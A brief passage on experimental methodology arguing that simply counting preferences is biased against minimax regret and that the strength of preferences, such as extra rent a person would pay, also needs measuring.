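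Counting preferences would also be biased against minimax regret, which may protect a few people from large losses while leaving everyone else slightly worse off. Experimenters should therefore also measure how much better the preferred option is, for instance by asking how much extra rent the person would pay to get it.
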